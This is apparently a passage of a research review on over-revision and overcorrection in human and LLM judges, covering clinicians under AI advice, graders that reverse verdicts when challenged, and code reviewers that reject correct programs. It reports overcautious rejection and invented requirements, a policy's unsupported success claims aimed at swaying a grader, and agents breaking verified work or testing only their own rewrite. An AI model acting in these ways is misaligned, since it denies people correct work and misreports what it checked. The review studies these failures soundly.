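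*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports a similar pattern among doctors assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct decision after a correct AI suggestion, which must have matched their own. The paper suggests algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's output, as an explanation. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant.

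### Wrong advice from a machine

Medical researchers call it a negative consultation when a decision aid's wrong advice overturns a clinician's correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The rate of negative consultations was about 7%, within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review had found in other specialties. The AI still improved the experts' performance overall. Under time limits, negative consultations led to larger errors but weren't more frequent.

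Rosbach and colleagues also estimated that the AI's number influenced the expert's final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. They call this anchoring, but equal weighting is right when two readings of the same image are independent and equally accurate. Whether the experts gave the AI too much weight depends on how accurate it was compared with them.

The effect of wrong advice can be much larger than 7%. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), a pilot study of lung cancer detection, radiologists working without AI missed 2.7% of abnormal chest X-rays. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the experimental condition. The false alarm rate rose from 51.4% without AI to at least 80.5% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality.

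Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct in order to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps include both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

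Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group's top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the group whose recommendations were unmodified. If the whole gap arose in the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 29 percentage points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

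The trial compares two groups and has no record of what each physician thought before reading the advice, so it can't show whether those who ended up wrong had given up a correct diagnosis or never formed one. Without a comparison group, counting how often physicians agree with a wrong suggestion would exaggerate its influence, because some might have made the same mistake unaided.

### Reading too much into a positive test

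Researchers can calculate how much a test result should change a probability estimate, because other studies have measured how accurate the tests are. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave 553 US primary care practitioners four short cases. The practitioners estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. About half were still in residency, the hospital training that follows medical school.

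Practitioners' estimates after a positive result were far too high in every case. They could have over-reacted to the test or started too high. To separate these explanations, the fourth column of the table shows the result of applying Bayes' rule to the practitioners' own starting estimate, using the test's published accuracy. This result is approximate because it is based on median answers.

| Test and disease | Median estimate before the test | Median estimate after a positive result | Where Bayes' rule leads from the first estimate | Probability according to the evidence |
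|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray for pneumonia | 80% | 95% | 91% | 46–65% |
| Mammogram for breast cancer | 5% | 50% | 41–63% | 3–9% |
| Exercise stress test for poor blood supply to the heart | 10% | 70% | 18–23% | 2–11% |
| Urine culture for urinary infection | 20% | 80% | 69% | 0–8.3% |

Practitioners over-reacted by a large amount only to the stress test. A positive result should multiply the odds of disease by between 2.0 and 2.7, but the median practitioner multiplied them by 21. For the other three tests, most of the error was in the estimate practitioners made before seeing the result. They put the chance of breast cancer at 5% before the mammogram, when the evidence supports 0.2% to 0.3%. Starting from 5%, raising the estimate to 50% after a positive mammogram is reasonable.

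Practitioners also under-reacted to one result, a negative mammogram. It should cut the odds of cancer to a quarter or less, but the median practitioner didn't change their estimate at all. Over-reacting to a weak test and ignoring a strong one fits the pattern that Augenblick and colleagues found elsewhere, but the small over-reaction to a positive mammogram doesn't fit, because that result is strong evidence.

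The errors would affect treatment, since 78.1% of the practitioners said they would treat for heart disease after the positive stress test. A later survey of 414 family doctors in Istanbul, *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024), found overestimates in all six cases, both before and after testing.

A grader that starts out too sure that a draft is bad will likewise seem to overreact to every hostile comment. Measuring its confidence before it reads the comment shows whether it was overconfident at the start or is overreacting to the comment.

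### The previous patient

Advice and test results concern the patient being diagnosed, but what happened to a different patient should usually make almost no difference. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, tested whether it does in the same veterans' hospital system as the triage-label study. The availability heuristic is judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Using data on 7,370 emergency physicians and 416,720 visits by breathless patients, Ly compared each physician's testing for pulmonary embolism before and after the physician diagnosed a case.

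In the ten days after such a diagnosis, physicians tested 1.4 more patients in every hundred (95% interval 0.42 to 2.34) than the usual 9.0. No later ten-day period showed a significant change. But the average rate over the full 60 days was 0.87 percentage points higher than over the 60 days before, so part of the increase may have lasted. Physicians did not order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays after an embolism, which suggests that they had not become more cautious in general.

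Ly could not determine whether the extra tests were unnecessary or whether physicians had been testing too little before. The second is plausible, since physicians in these hospitals were less likely to test patients for embolism when the triage label mentioned heart failure.

A 2021 study of obstetrics by Manasvini Singh, a health economist at UMass Amherst, shows over-revision more clearly. According to the university, the study covered 86,345 deliveries by 231 physicians at two hospitals over 21 years. After a caesarean with complications, the same physician's next patient was 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to deliver vaginally, depending on the statistical model. After a vaginal delivery with complications, the next patient was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more likely to have a caesarean.

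Li and Colby (2021) point out in their commentary on the study, *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, that switching after a bad outcome makes sense if the next patient closely resembles the last, but consecutive patients rarely do. In the study, only the immediately preceding delivery had an effect, and the effect disappeared when the deliveries were more than 72 hours apart. More experienced physicians switched more often. Switching was followed by slightly worse outcomes for mothers and babies.

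The fading is good evidence that this was not ordinary learning. If an obstetrician has seen complications in 20 of 200 caesareans, one more caesarean with complications makes it 21 of 201, which raises the rate from 10.0% to 10.4%. That change is small, but there is no reason for it to vanish within three days.

Both effects are small compared with those of wrong advice. A grader that starts each essay in a new context can't react to the previous essay, but one that marks a whole batch in a single conversation could. A developer might also over-revise by rewriting a rubric after one embarrassing failure. Nobody seems to have measured either effect in AI grading.

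### How one model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

Kumaran and colleagues found that the models they tested overweighted contrary advice, using an experiment that would be impossible with people. They asked a model a question and recorded its confidence, then asked again in a second prompt that either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". When the answer was hidden, the model had no memory of having given it, but the researchers knew what it had been and how confident the model was.

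Most of the tests used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, and 2,000 questions about which of two latitudes belonged to a city. The second prompt also described an adviser, another model that the researchers had invented, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it or gave no visible answer. The researchers calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, rescaled to match how often it was right.

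Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of trials when that answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. The table breaks down those averages by type of advice. It also compares Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with the ideal confidence, calculated by applying Bayes' rule to the same starting confidence.

| Advice | Changed answer, first answer shown | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Confidence compared with ideal, shown | Confidence compared with ideal, hidden |
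|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 12% | 21 points too high | almost exact |
| Supporting | 0% | near 0% | 9 points too high | 5 points too high |
| Opposing | 39.2% | 85.0% | 9 points too high | 30 points too low |

The figure of about 12% can be calculated from the others because each type of advice came up equally often. It reflects random sampling and small differences in the prompt, so this much change is expected even when nobody has said anything new.

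Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice lowered confidence by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, on average, while supporting advice raised it by only 1.10 times the prescribed amount. Gemma is therefore too likely to keep an answer it can see and too likely to abandon one when someone disagrees, and in many conversations both effects operate at once.

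A grader that is 80% confident in its verdict should drop to about 63% when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. If its earlier verdict is hidden, the grader overweights the advice and drops to about 37%, which reverses the verdict. If it can see its earlier verdict, the overweighting ratio is 2.0 after removing the boost from seeing that verdict. The advice then subtracts about 34 points and the visible verdict adds about 21, leaving confidence at 67%. The grader keeps its verdict and ends up close to the correct confidence, but only because two large errors nearly cancel. This is a rough illustration, because the ratios are averages over many levels of confidence and accuracy.

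The imbalance between opposing and supporting advice also makes the grader less confident, on average, after it seeks a second opinion. In the same example with the earlier verdict hidden, supporting advice would raise the grader's confidence from 80% to about 91%. But the adviser disagrees 38% of the time, so the grader's average confidence after consulting it would be about 71%. A rational grader's average would stay at 80%.

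Gemma also gave weight to uninformative advice. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is guessing. Gemma still switched more often than not when such an adviser disagreed and its own first answer was hidden, unless its initial confidence was above 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. A rational judge would use thresholds of 50%, 60% and 70% for the three advisers.

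Kumaran and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for Gemma's tendency to keep its first answer. Gemma was not just copying, because when they replaced its answer with a wrong one on an easy task, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time. The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model, with Gemma changing the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden. Attributing a grader's old verdict to another grader may still not remove the verdict's influence, because in the compliance experiment GPT-4.1's labels shifted towards those a smaller model had produced.

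The cause of the overweighting is less clear. Training on human preferences can teach models to defer to users, but Kumaran and colleagues note that a deferential model should overweight agreement as well as disagreement, and Gemma barely overweighted agreement. The larger Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed both biases. The reasoning model o1-preview also favoured its own answers when it could see them, but the researchers couldn't measure its updates without access to its probabilities. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang (2025) found that attachment to earlier choices varied greatly with the prompt's wording and the context the model kept, and might be weaker in larger models.

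### Graders under challenge

Dutta and Moharir (2026) tested graders directly in *Stability vs. Manipulability*. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose the better of two responses to each of 100 prompts from two common benchmarks. They then continued the conversation in different ways without changing the responses.

The graders rarely changed their verdicts when nobody objected. Only two of 200 verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the original prompt, and none changed when they neutrally asked the grader to reconsider. The researchers had set the models to give their most probable output every time, so stable verdicts were expected when the prompt was repeated. The neutral request is more informative because it altered the prompt and still changed no verdicts.

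Dutta and Moharir next challenged each verdict and pushed the grader towards the other response. The challenges expressed doubt, appealed to authority or offered an argument. The graders reversed 49% of their verdicts overall and 74% after an appeal to authority. Where human preferences were available as a standard, 64% of the reversals were harmful, meaning they moved away from the response people had preferred.

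That 64% partly reflects how often the graders had been right to begin with. When challenged, they gave up 45% of their right verdicts and corrected 54% of their wrong ones. Since 68% of the original verdicts were right, the backfires outnumbered the corrections, and these rates imply that accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points. If 50% had been right, the same rates would have produced a small gain.

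If a challenge always opposes the verdict, we can't tell whether a grader that reverses is following the challenger or just abandoning its verdict. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a counterbalanced test, choosing which response the challenge would favour regardless of the grader's verdict. The graders reversed 19.4% of their verdicts, and 31.7% after an appeal to authority. But they chose the favoured response 49.4% of the time after a challenge, compared with 51.3% after neutral reconsideration, so the challenges did not, on net, steer them toward it.

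Since the graders had only two responses to choose from, these figures imply that about 9% of verdicts moved towards the favoured response and about 11% moved away from it. The graders abandoned their verdicts roughly as often when the challenge supported them as when it opposed them. They seem to have treated the challenge itself as a sign that they had made a mistake. In this they resemble the clinicians who gave up correct ear diagnoses after an AI had agreed with them, except that the graders were almost perfectly consistent when nobody challenged them.

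The counterbalanced test also suggests that the 49% figure is less general than it appeared. About half of its challenges opposed the verdict, and by the same arithmetic, these overturned only about 18% of verdicts. Agreement with human preferences also fell less, from 63.7% to 60.5%, compared with a fall from 67% to 48% after appeals to authority in the main test. The effect of a challenge may therefore depend heavily on small changes in how it is presented.

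The graders' stated confidence gave little warning of a reversal. It was between 70 and 100 out of 100 for every verdict, including those they later reversed. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) offers a possible explanation. A model's stated confidence mostly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, while the probabilities it assigns to possible answers are a better guide to whether it is right. A developer who wants to identify fragile verdicts would therefore do better to use those probabilities, if the grader's interface provides them.

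Disagreement between graders was a more useful warning. In the main test, graders reversed their verdicts 43% of the time on the 83 pairs where the two had initially agreed, and 75% of the time on the 17 where they hadn't. Their explanations for reversals also shared little wording with the originals. Dutta and Moharir suspect that the graders were justifying a change they had already made, since a grader that had found a specific mistake in its reasoning might be expected to keep the rest.

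With repeated challenges, the share of changed verdicts could fall as well as rise. In a sequence of three challenges from the counterbalanced test, 10.2% of verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, then 39.0% after an appeal to authority and 18.6% after an argument. Many verdicts had returned to the original, so the final verdict depended partly on when the conversation stopped.

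Two models from 2024 and 100 prompts are a narrow basis for conclusions about graders in general. Nobody seems to have repeated either this experiment or the two-turn experiment on the strongest models of 2026. Models do seem to differ. In Lee's tests, one small model gave up right answers more than three times as often as another when challenged on the same science questions. But this evidence doesn't show whether current graders give up right verdicts less often than GPT-4o did.

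### When the policy answers its critic

A training loop rarely includes someone who argues with the grader, but the policy can fill that role. Its revision might open with a note saying that it has dealt with every criticism, or that one criticism was mistaken. If the software passes that note to the grader, the note is very like a challenge to the grader's last verdict.

Unlike Dutta and Moharir's challenges, such a note comes with revised work. A grader that failed the essay for missing sources should change its verdict if the sources are now there. But the evidence for changing it is in the essay, and the note adds very little. Suppose the policy claims success in 95% of its good revisions and 90% of its bad ones. A grader that is 80% confident the new draft still fails should drop to about 79% on reading the claim. If training rewards drafts that come with such claims, the policy will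 learn to make them every time, and the claims will then carry no information.

A grader like Gemma could still react strongly, since it often deferred to an adviser that was only guessing. The error would then usually favour the policy, because the challenged verdict is a fail. A note that identifies where to look, such as the paragraph with the new source, is more useful because the grader can check it.

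The same prompt may also contain the old failing score, which tends to pull the new score down. The two influences could partly cancel, as they did when Gemma's prompt contained both its own answer and opposing advice, and the essay might then get roughly the right mark. But if a developer removed the old score to prevent anchoring and left the policy's note in place, the grader could pass too much.

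## Overcorrection: faulting work that is correct

Overcorrection changes how readily a grader finds fault, so it affects every draft the grader reads, including the first. It differs from over-revision, in which the grader changes a verdict it has already reached. A grader that fails sound essays because it was prompted to be tough has overcorrected, even if it would give each essay the same verdict on a second reading.

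When a grader fails one correct essay, it may be too strict or may just have made an ordinary mistake. To tell the difference, researchers need its verdicts on many drafts, some correct and some faulty. They also need a reliable record of which drafts are correct, and they have found this hard to get right.

### Strictness and the ability to tell good work from bad

Signal detection theory, which began with radar operators, separates how strict a judge is from how well the judge can tell two kinds of case apart. Treat each rejection as an alarm. The hit rate is the share of faulty drafts that the grader rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that it rejects. The theory assumes that every draft arouses some amount of suspicion, and that the grader rejects a draft when suspicion passes a threshold, the criterion. In the standard version, suspicion follows two bell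 curves of equal width, one for correct drafts and a higher one for faulty drafts. The distance between their peaks is the grader's sensitivity, d′. (Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate, which is a different quantity.) The formulas are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. The criterion c is zero for a grader that misses faults as often as it raises false alarms, and negative for a stricter one.

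Suppose a grader rejects 84.1% of faulty essays and 15.9% of sound ones. The z-values are 1 and −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. The developer then adds a line to the prompt telling the grader not to let weak work through, and it rejects 93.3% of faulty essays and 30.9% of sound ones. The z-values are now 1.5 and −0.5. Sensitivity (d′) is still 2, but c has fallen to −0.5. The grader catches more faulty essays but is no better at telling them from sound ones.

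Whether the stricter prompt is worth using depends on how many of the essays are faulty. If 90 in 100 are faulty, it catches about eight more of them and wrongly rejects one or two more sound essays. If only 10 are faulty, it catches one more and wrongly rejects 13 or 14 more. When half the essays are faulty, the stricter threshold is the best one if passing a bad essay does about 2.7 times as much harm as failing a good one. When 10 in 100 are faulty, that figure rises to about 24. A prompt that suits a weak policy can therefore become too strict as the policy improves and fewer of its essays are faulty.

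### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a written requirement and a short program and asked whether the program met it, without letting them run the code. The programs came from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, with a correct and a buggy version for each of more than 700 tasks. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest added a request for corrected code if the answer was no. The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected, averaged over the three collections.

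| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.4% | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | 26.9% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 45.6% | 37.1% | 61.9% |
| Average | 41.9% | 51.0% | 60.7% |

All five models rejected more correct programs under the fullest prompt than when they gave only a verdict. They also accepted fewer buggy ones, 7.9% on average compared with 11.5%. Gemini's results on HumanEval closely fit a shift in threshold. It rejected 94.5% of buggy programs, up from 91.5%, and 34.1% of correct ones, up from 25.6%. Its ability to tell the two apart (d′) stayed at 2.0, while its threshold for rejecting a program (c) fell from −0.4 to −0.6. Asking only for an explanation had less consistent effects. On HumanEval it made Mistral more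 lenient, so that it rejected fewer correct programs and accepted about twice as many buggy ones.

The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so a model's written reasons can't have caused it to reject the program. The request for an explanation must have been enough to cause this, perhaps because asking a model to fix code implies that something is wrong with it. GPT-4o's answers are consistent with that possibility. In 61 cases its explanation contradicted its verdict, and in 93% of those it had rejected a program that its explanation appeared to approve.

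Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons behind 4,190 of these rejections. Nearly half (48.2%) were broad claims of faulty logic, often with no input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% were complaints that the program broke an unstated requirement, a mistake an essay grader could make just as easily.

Their remedy is a filter that uses the proposed fix as evidence. When a model rejects a program and supplies a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on further inputs that GPT-4o generates from the requirement. If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary and the filter overturns the rejection. It also overturns the rejection if the original passes and the fix fails. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the filter returns to the benchmark's own tests and lets the model judge again up to twice,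 keeping the rejection if the result is still unclear.

The filter cut average false rejection from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptance rose slightly in most settings, by 2.5 percentage points for four of the five models on QuixBugs, where the tests are thin. A developer with a good set of tests could run them on the program and skip the grader, so the filter is only useful if it also works with the few examples a reviewer would normally have.

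### The same programs with corrected labels

In November 2026, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original programs and prompts but six newer models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.1, Qwen 3.8, MiMo V2.6 and GLM 5.3. It also added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks and checked every label against the strongest public tests available.

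The labels were unreliable. The MBPP test code defined its checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded counted as passing. The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 distinct tasks, so one wrong label could count against a model several times. Of the 528 distinct buggy versions, 277 didn't compile, mostly because of indentation errors that the prompts had told the models to ignore. The audit left 424 programs labeled correct and 612 labeled buggy. Farrag then looked for inputs that would break the 424 and found that 79 of them were defective too.

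On the audited programs, the models rejected 10.6% of correct code when asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% when asked for an explanation and a fix. When each model's verdicts are compared on the same programs, the rate rises by 5.4 percentage points from the shortest prompt to the fullest (95% interval 4.0 to 6.7), and it rises for all six models. With the newly found defects taken into account, the rates for those two prompts fall to 3.7% and 5.9%. These may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched hardest among programs that a model had rejected and probably missed some defects in the others.

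The next table gives the signal-detection measures d′ and c for both studies. The values are rough because they come from rates averaged over models that differ a good deal.

| Models, labels and prompt | Buggy programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, original labels, verdict only | 88.5% | 41.9% | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| Original models, original labels, explanation and fix | 92.1% | 60.7% | 1.1 | −0.8 |
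| Newer models, original labels, verdict only | 93.2% | 14.9% | 2.5 | −0.2 |
| Newer models, original labels, explanation and fix | 94.4% | 20.3% | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Newer models, corrected labels, verdict only | 99.0% | 3.7% | 4.1 | −0.3 |
| Newer models, corrected labels, explanation and fix | 99.2% | 5.9% | 4.0 | −0.4 |

For the newer models, the fullest prompt hardly changed sensitivity and made the criterion stricter, which is the same kind of effect Jin and Chen found. The increase was much smaller in absolute terms but similar in proportion. The rate under the fullest prompt was 1.37 times the verdict-only rate on the original labels, compared with 1.45 times in the original study.

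Wrong labels can't explain most of the original result. On the same programs, with the same labels and scoring, the newer models rejected a third as many "correct" programs as the original models did. By a rough estimate, even if a quarter of the programs labelled correct were really faulty, somewhat more than Farrag's counts suggest, and the original models rejected all of them, those models would still have rejected nearly half of the rest under the fullest prompt. Farrag can't say how much of the improvement came from better models, because the sampling settings and system prompts also changed. Wrong labels matter far more to the newer models' results, since most of the apparent overcorrection on the audited programs turned out to be rejection of programs with real defects.

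Stronger models from the same makers did better still. Under the fullest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the audited correct programs and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. A coding agent with permission to run code, identified in its logs as GPT-6.2 Astra, still rejected 18.2% of the correct HumanEval programs, though it accepted none of the buggy ones. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own rewrite and tested only the rewrite, so the tests could not show whether the original had a fault.

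The fix-based filter also worked, but its effect was smaller. It overturned 62 of 195 false rejections of Python programs, lowering the false rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6%. It did about as well with only the examples printed in the requirement as with the hidden tests, so the objection that it needs good tests does not apply, at least to short functions. The filter was often right to let a rejection stand. In 64 cases, the fix and the "correct" program gave different outputs on a valid input, and the requirement supported the fix in 57 of them and the original program in two.

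Farrag estimates that if 10 of every 100 submitted programs are buggy, the fullest prompt adds about two false rejections but yields about nine working repairs. A developer who will read the comments may well accept that tradeoff, but one who uses only the verdict, as a reward or a gate, gets the extra false rejections without the repairs.

### Correct hardware designs that graders reject

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found the same lopsided errors in hardware code, using labels confirmed by simulation. Twelve models judged 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each pair had one correct and one buggy module, which the models saw separately. In total, they rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to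 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Many of the mistaken rejections came from misapplied language rules or invented requirements about timing and coding style.

The wide range shows that a model can be hard to fool without being harsh. A high hit rate is poor evidence of skill, since a grader that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every bug. When Mahmud checked the explanations behind correct rejections, 94% named the real defect, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each gave eight or nine explanations that relied on false technical claims.

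The order of the verdict and the reason mattered a great deal for weaker models. Mahmud's standard format put the verdict first. For three models that gave short answers, reversing the order raised accuracy by an average of 8 points, and also telling them to trace the circuit step by step brought the gain to between 11 and 16 points. The tracing instruction did not help when the verdict still came first. These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that putting the verdict first worked better, but they measured the quality of the trained policy, and their graders checked one rubric criterion at a time. A developer would have to test both orders on the task at hand.

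A majority vote of five answers from the same model didn't help either, because more than nine in ten modules received five identical votes. A threshold that is too strict produces the same mistake every time, so averaging can't remove it.

### Clinicians under pressure not to miss a disease

In 2004, the US government's health insurance agency tightened a hospital quality standard, cutting the time limit for giving pneumonia patients their first antibiotic from eight hours after arrival to four. Hospitals' results were public, so a physician who hesitated over a possible case risked a visible failure, while giving antibiotics to someone without pneumonia did not lower the hospital's score on that measure.

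In *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, Kanwar, Brar and colleagues compared patients from before and after the change. According to The Hospitalist, the share of pneumonia diagnoses that proved correct fell from about 76% in 2003 to 59% in 2005. False diagnoses therefore rose from about 0.3 to 0.7 for every true one. The share of patients who had blood cultures before antibiotics rose from 47% to 70%, and antibiotic use per patient also increased. Deaths did not differ significantly between the two periods.

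A study at another hospital suggests the same. Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, reviewed 255 admissions under the eight-hour standard and 293 under the four-hour standard, by NEJM Clinician's count. O'Reilly (2008) reported in a medical newspaper that misdiagnosis increased by 39%.

Both are before-and-after studies, so other changes in those years could have contributed. The standard also demanded speed. Physicians may have lowered their threshold for diagnosing pneumonia, or they may have had less time to gather evidence, which would reduce d′. Telling these explanations apart would require a count of the pneumonias they missed. The harm from a false diagnosis is better established. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* found that 12.0% of 17,290 adults treated for pneumonia in 48 Michigan hospitals had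 been wrongly diagnosed. Among those patients, a full course of antibiotics was associated with side effects.

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* reports both missed cancers and false alarms across 2.9 million readings of mammograms, which radiologists work through in batches. In the first three readings of a batch, they caught 93.2% of cancers and raised false alarms on 6.5% of healthy women. After the 66th, they caught 83.7% and raised false alarms on 3.5%. In signal-detection terms, discrimination (d′) fell from 3.0 to 2.8 and the threshold (c) rose from 0 to 0.4, so most of the change was in the threshold. If 5 women in every 1,000 have cancer, reading at the early threshold finds one more cancer for roughly every 60 extra false alarms. Many people would accept that trade-off in cancer screening, but few would accept it from a grader looking for missing footnotes.

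The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because nobody had told these radiologists to be more or less careful and cancers were more common among the early mammograms. A smaller study comes closer to testing an instruction. In Littlefair's *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making*, radiologists read images with extra clinical information, as an expert witness in a malpractice case would. They found more lung nodules, but they also raised more false alarms in the lobe under suspicion. They raised fewer elsewhere in the lungs, and their accuracy on whole cases didn't change. The extra information seems to have made them stricter only about the suspected lobe.

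Expectations can also move the threshold. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, radiologists missed more cancers in ordinary screening, where about 1% of cases had cancer, than in a laboratory session where cancer was common. The grader that Deng and colleagues trained on mostly faulty programs made the opposite error, learning to reject programs without testing them.

### A finished draft that keeps coming back

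A grader that has to find a fault in every revision round can never approve a finished draft. The writer has to keep changing something, and once the real faults are gone, every change risks damaging correct work. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) describe such a requirement in a revision method for industrial documents, where the critique must name exactly three flaws. They compared the results with unrevised answers but didn't measure what happened to drafts that were already correct.

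Little direct evidence addresses that question, and nearly all of it concerns code. An ideal experiment would send correct drafts through several rounds with a grader that must find fault and, separately, with one that is free to approve them, but none of the studies below does quite that.

Farrag ran the fixes that models proposed for correct programs they had wrongly rejected. Excluding the programs known to be defective, 35 of 121 fixes (28.9%) failed the tests or didn't run. If every edit carried that risk, a correct program would have a 36% chance of still working after three forced edits. The true risk per edit could be anywhere from 14% to 44%, and a later round might repair the damage.

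A reviewer that is free to leave a draft unchanged can still make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote programs for 116 contest problems and another reviewed each program once, without running it, and returned a final version. Claude Opus 4.7's drafts were correct 91.4% of the time. After GPT-5.5 reviewed them, accuracy fell to 82.8%, because the reviewer broke 13 correct programs and repaired only three faulty ones. When GPT-5.5 wrote the drafts and Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. Review helped more when more of the drafts were wrong, as the arithmetic of correction and backfire predicts.

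Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) come closest to testing needless criticism in *Looping Is Not Reliability*. They gave two small models a correct program and a fault report from an earlier, broken version. The larger, 14-billion-parameter model broke the program in 34 of 135 trials, compared with 4 of 135 when the report described the current code. In one task, the smaller model had repaired a cipher that shifted letters by 12 places instead of 4. When shown the old report, it changed the 4 back to 12 in all five trials. But the larger model also broke 17 programs when given neutral text of the same length, so simply being asked to revise caused some of the damage.

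When Gao and colleagues made the smaller model revise its programs three times with up-to-date test reports, 82.0% were correct after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. The decline didn't appear when the reports gave only pass or fail. In 16.0% of the attempts, the model produced a correct program but ended with an incorrect one.

Saying that work is wrong may do more harm than criticizing the reasoning behind it. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) challenged each model on only 20 correct answers. GPT-5.2 gave up four of them (20%), while some other models gave up none. The cause was a line telling the model it had been wrong earlier. Critiques of the reasoning without that line overturned no correct answers.

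Stronger evidence of the same kind comes from agents working on files and online services. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, let 14 recent models work on tasks in six domains until their work was verified as correct, then falsely blamed it for a later problem. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the correct work in 12.5% of runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. Stronger models often did so after citing the evidence that the work was sound. The rates could be much lower for routine comments from a grader, because these agents faced accusations, sometimes from a supposed superior, about facts they had no way to check.

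Some models revise their own work without breaking much that was correct. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes a model trained to revise its own code, which broke only 1.2% of correct solutions as judged by public tests and 5.0% as judged by private ones. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) also found limited losses when models repeatedly critiqued their own answers to reasoning problems. Very small models seem to need outside help, since *Feedback Over Form* (2026) found that they avoided losses only if the revision loop was stopped early.

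Software around the writer can also protect finished work, though it may leave more faults unrepaired. Gao and colleagues tried a loop that kept the last version to pass its tests and rejected any revision that failed them. None of 135 correct programs ended up broken, compared with 13 in the ordinary loop, but the model repaired only 93 of 135 faulty programs instead of 100. Mao and colleagues told agents to produce new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. For the two models they tested, this reduced damage from 41.9% of runs to 13.2%. In a grading loop, the same rule would require the grader to point to a specific failure in the current draft before the writer changes anything that has already passed.

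## What these errors do to scores and to training

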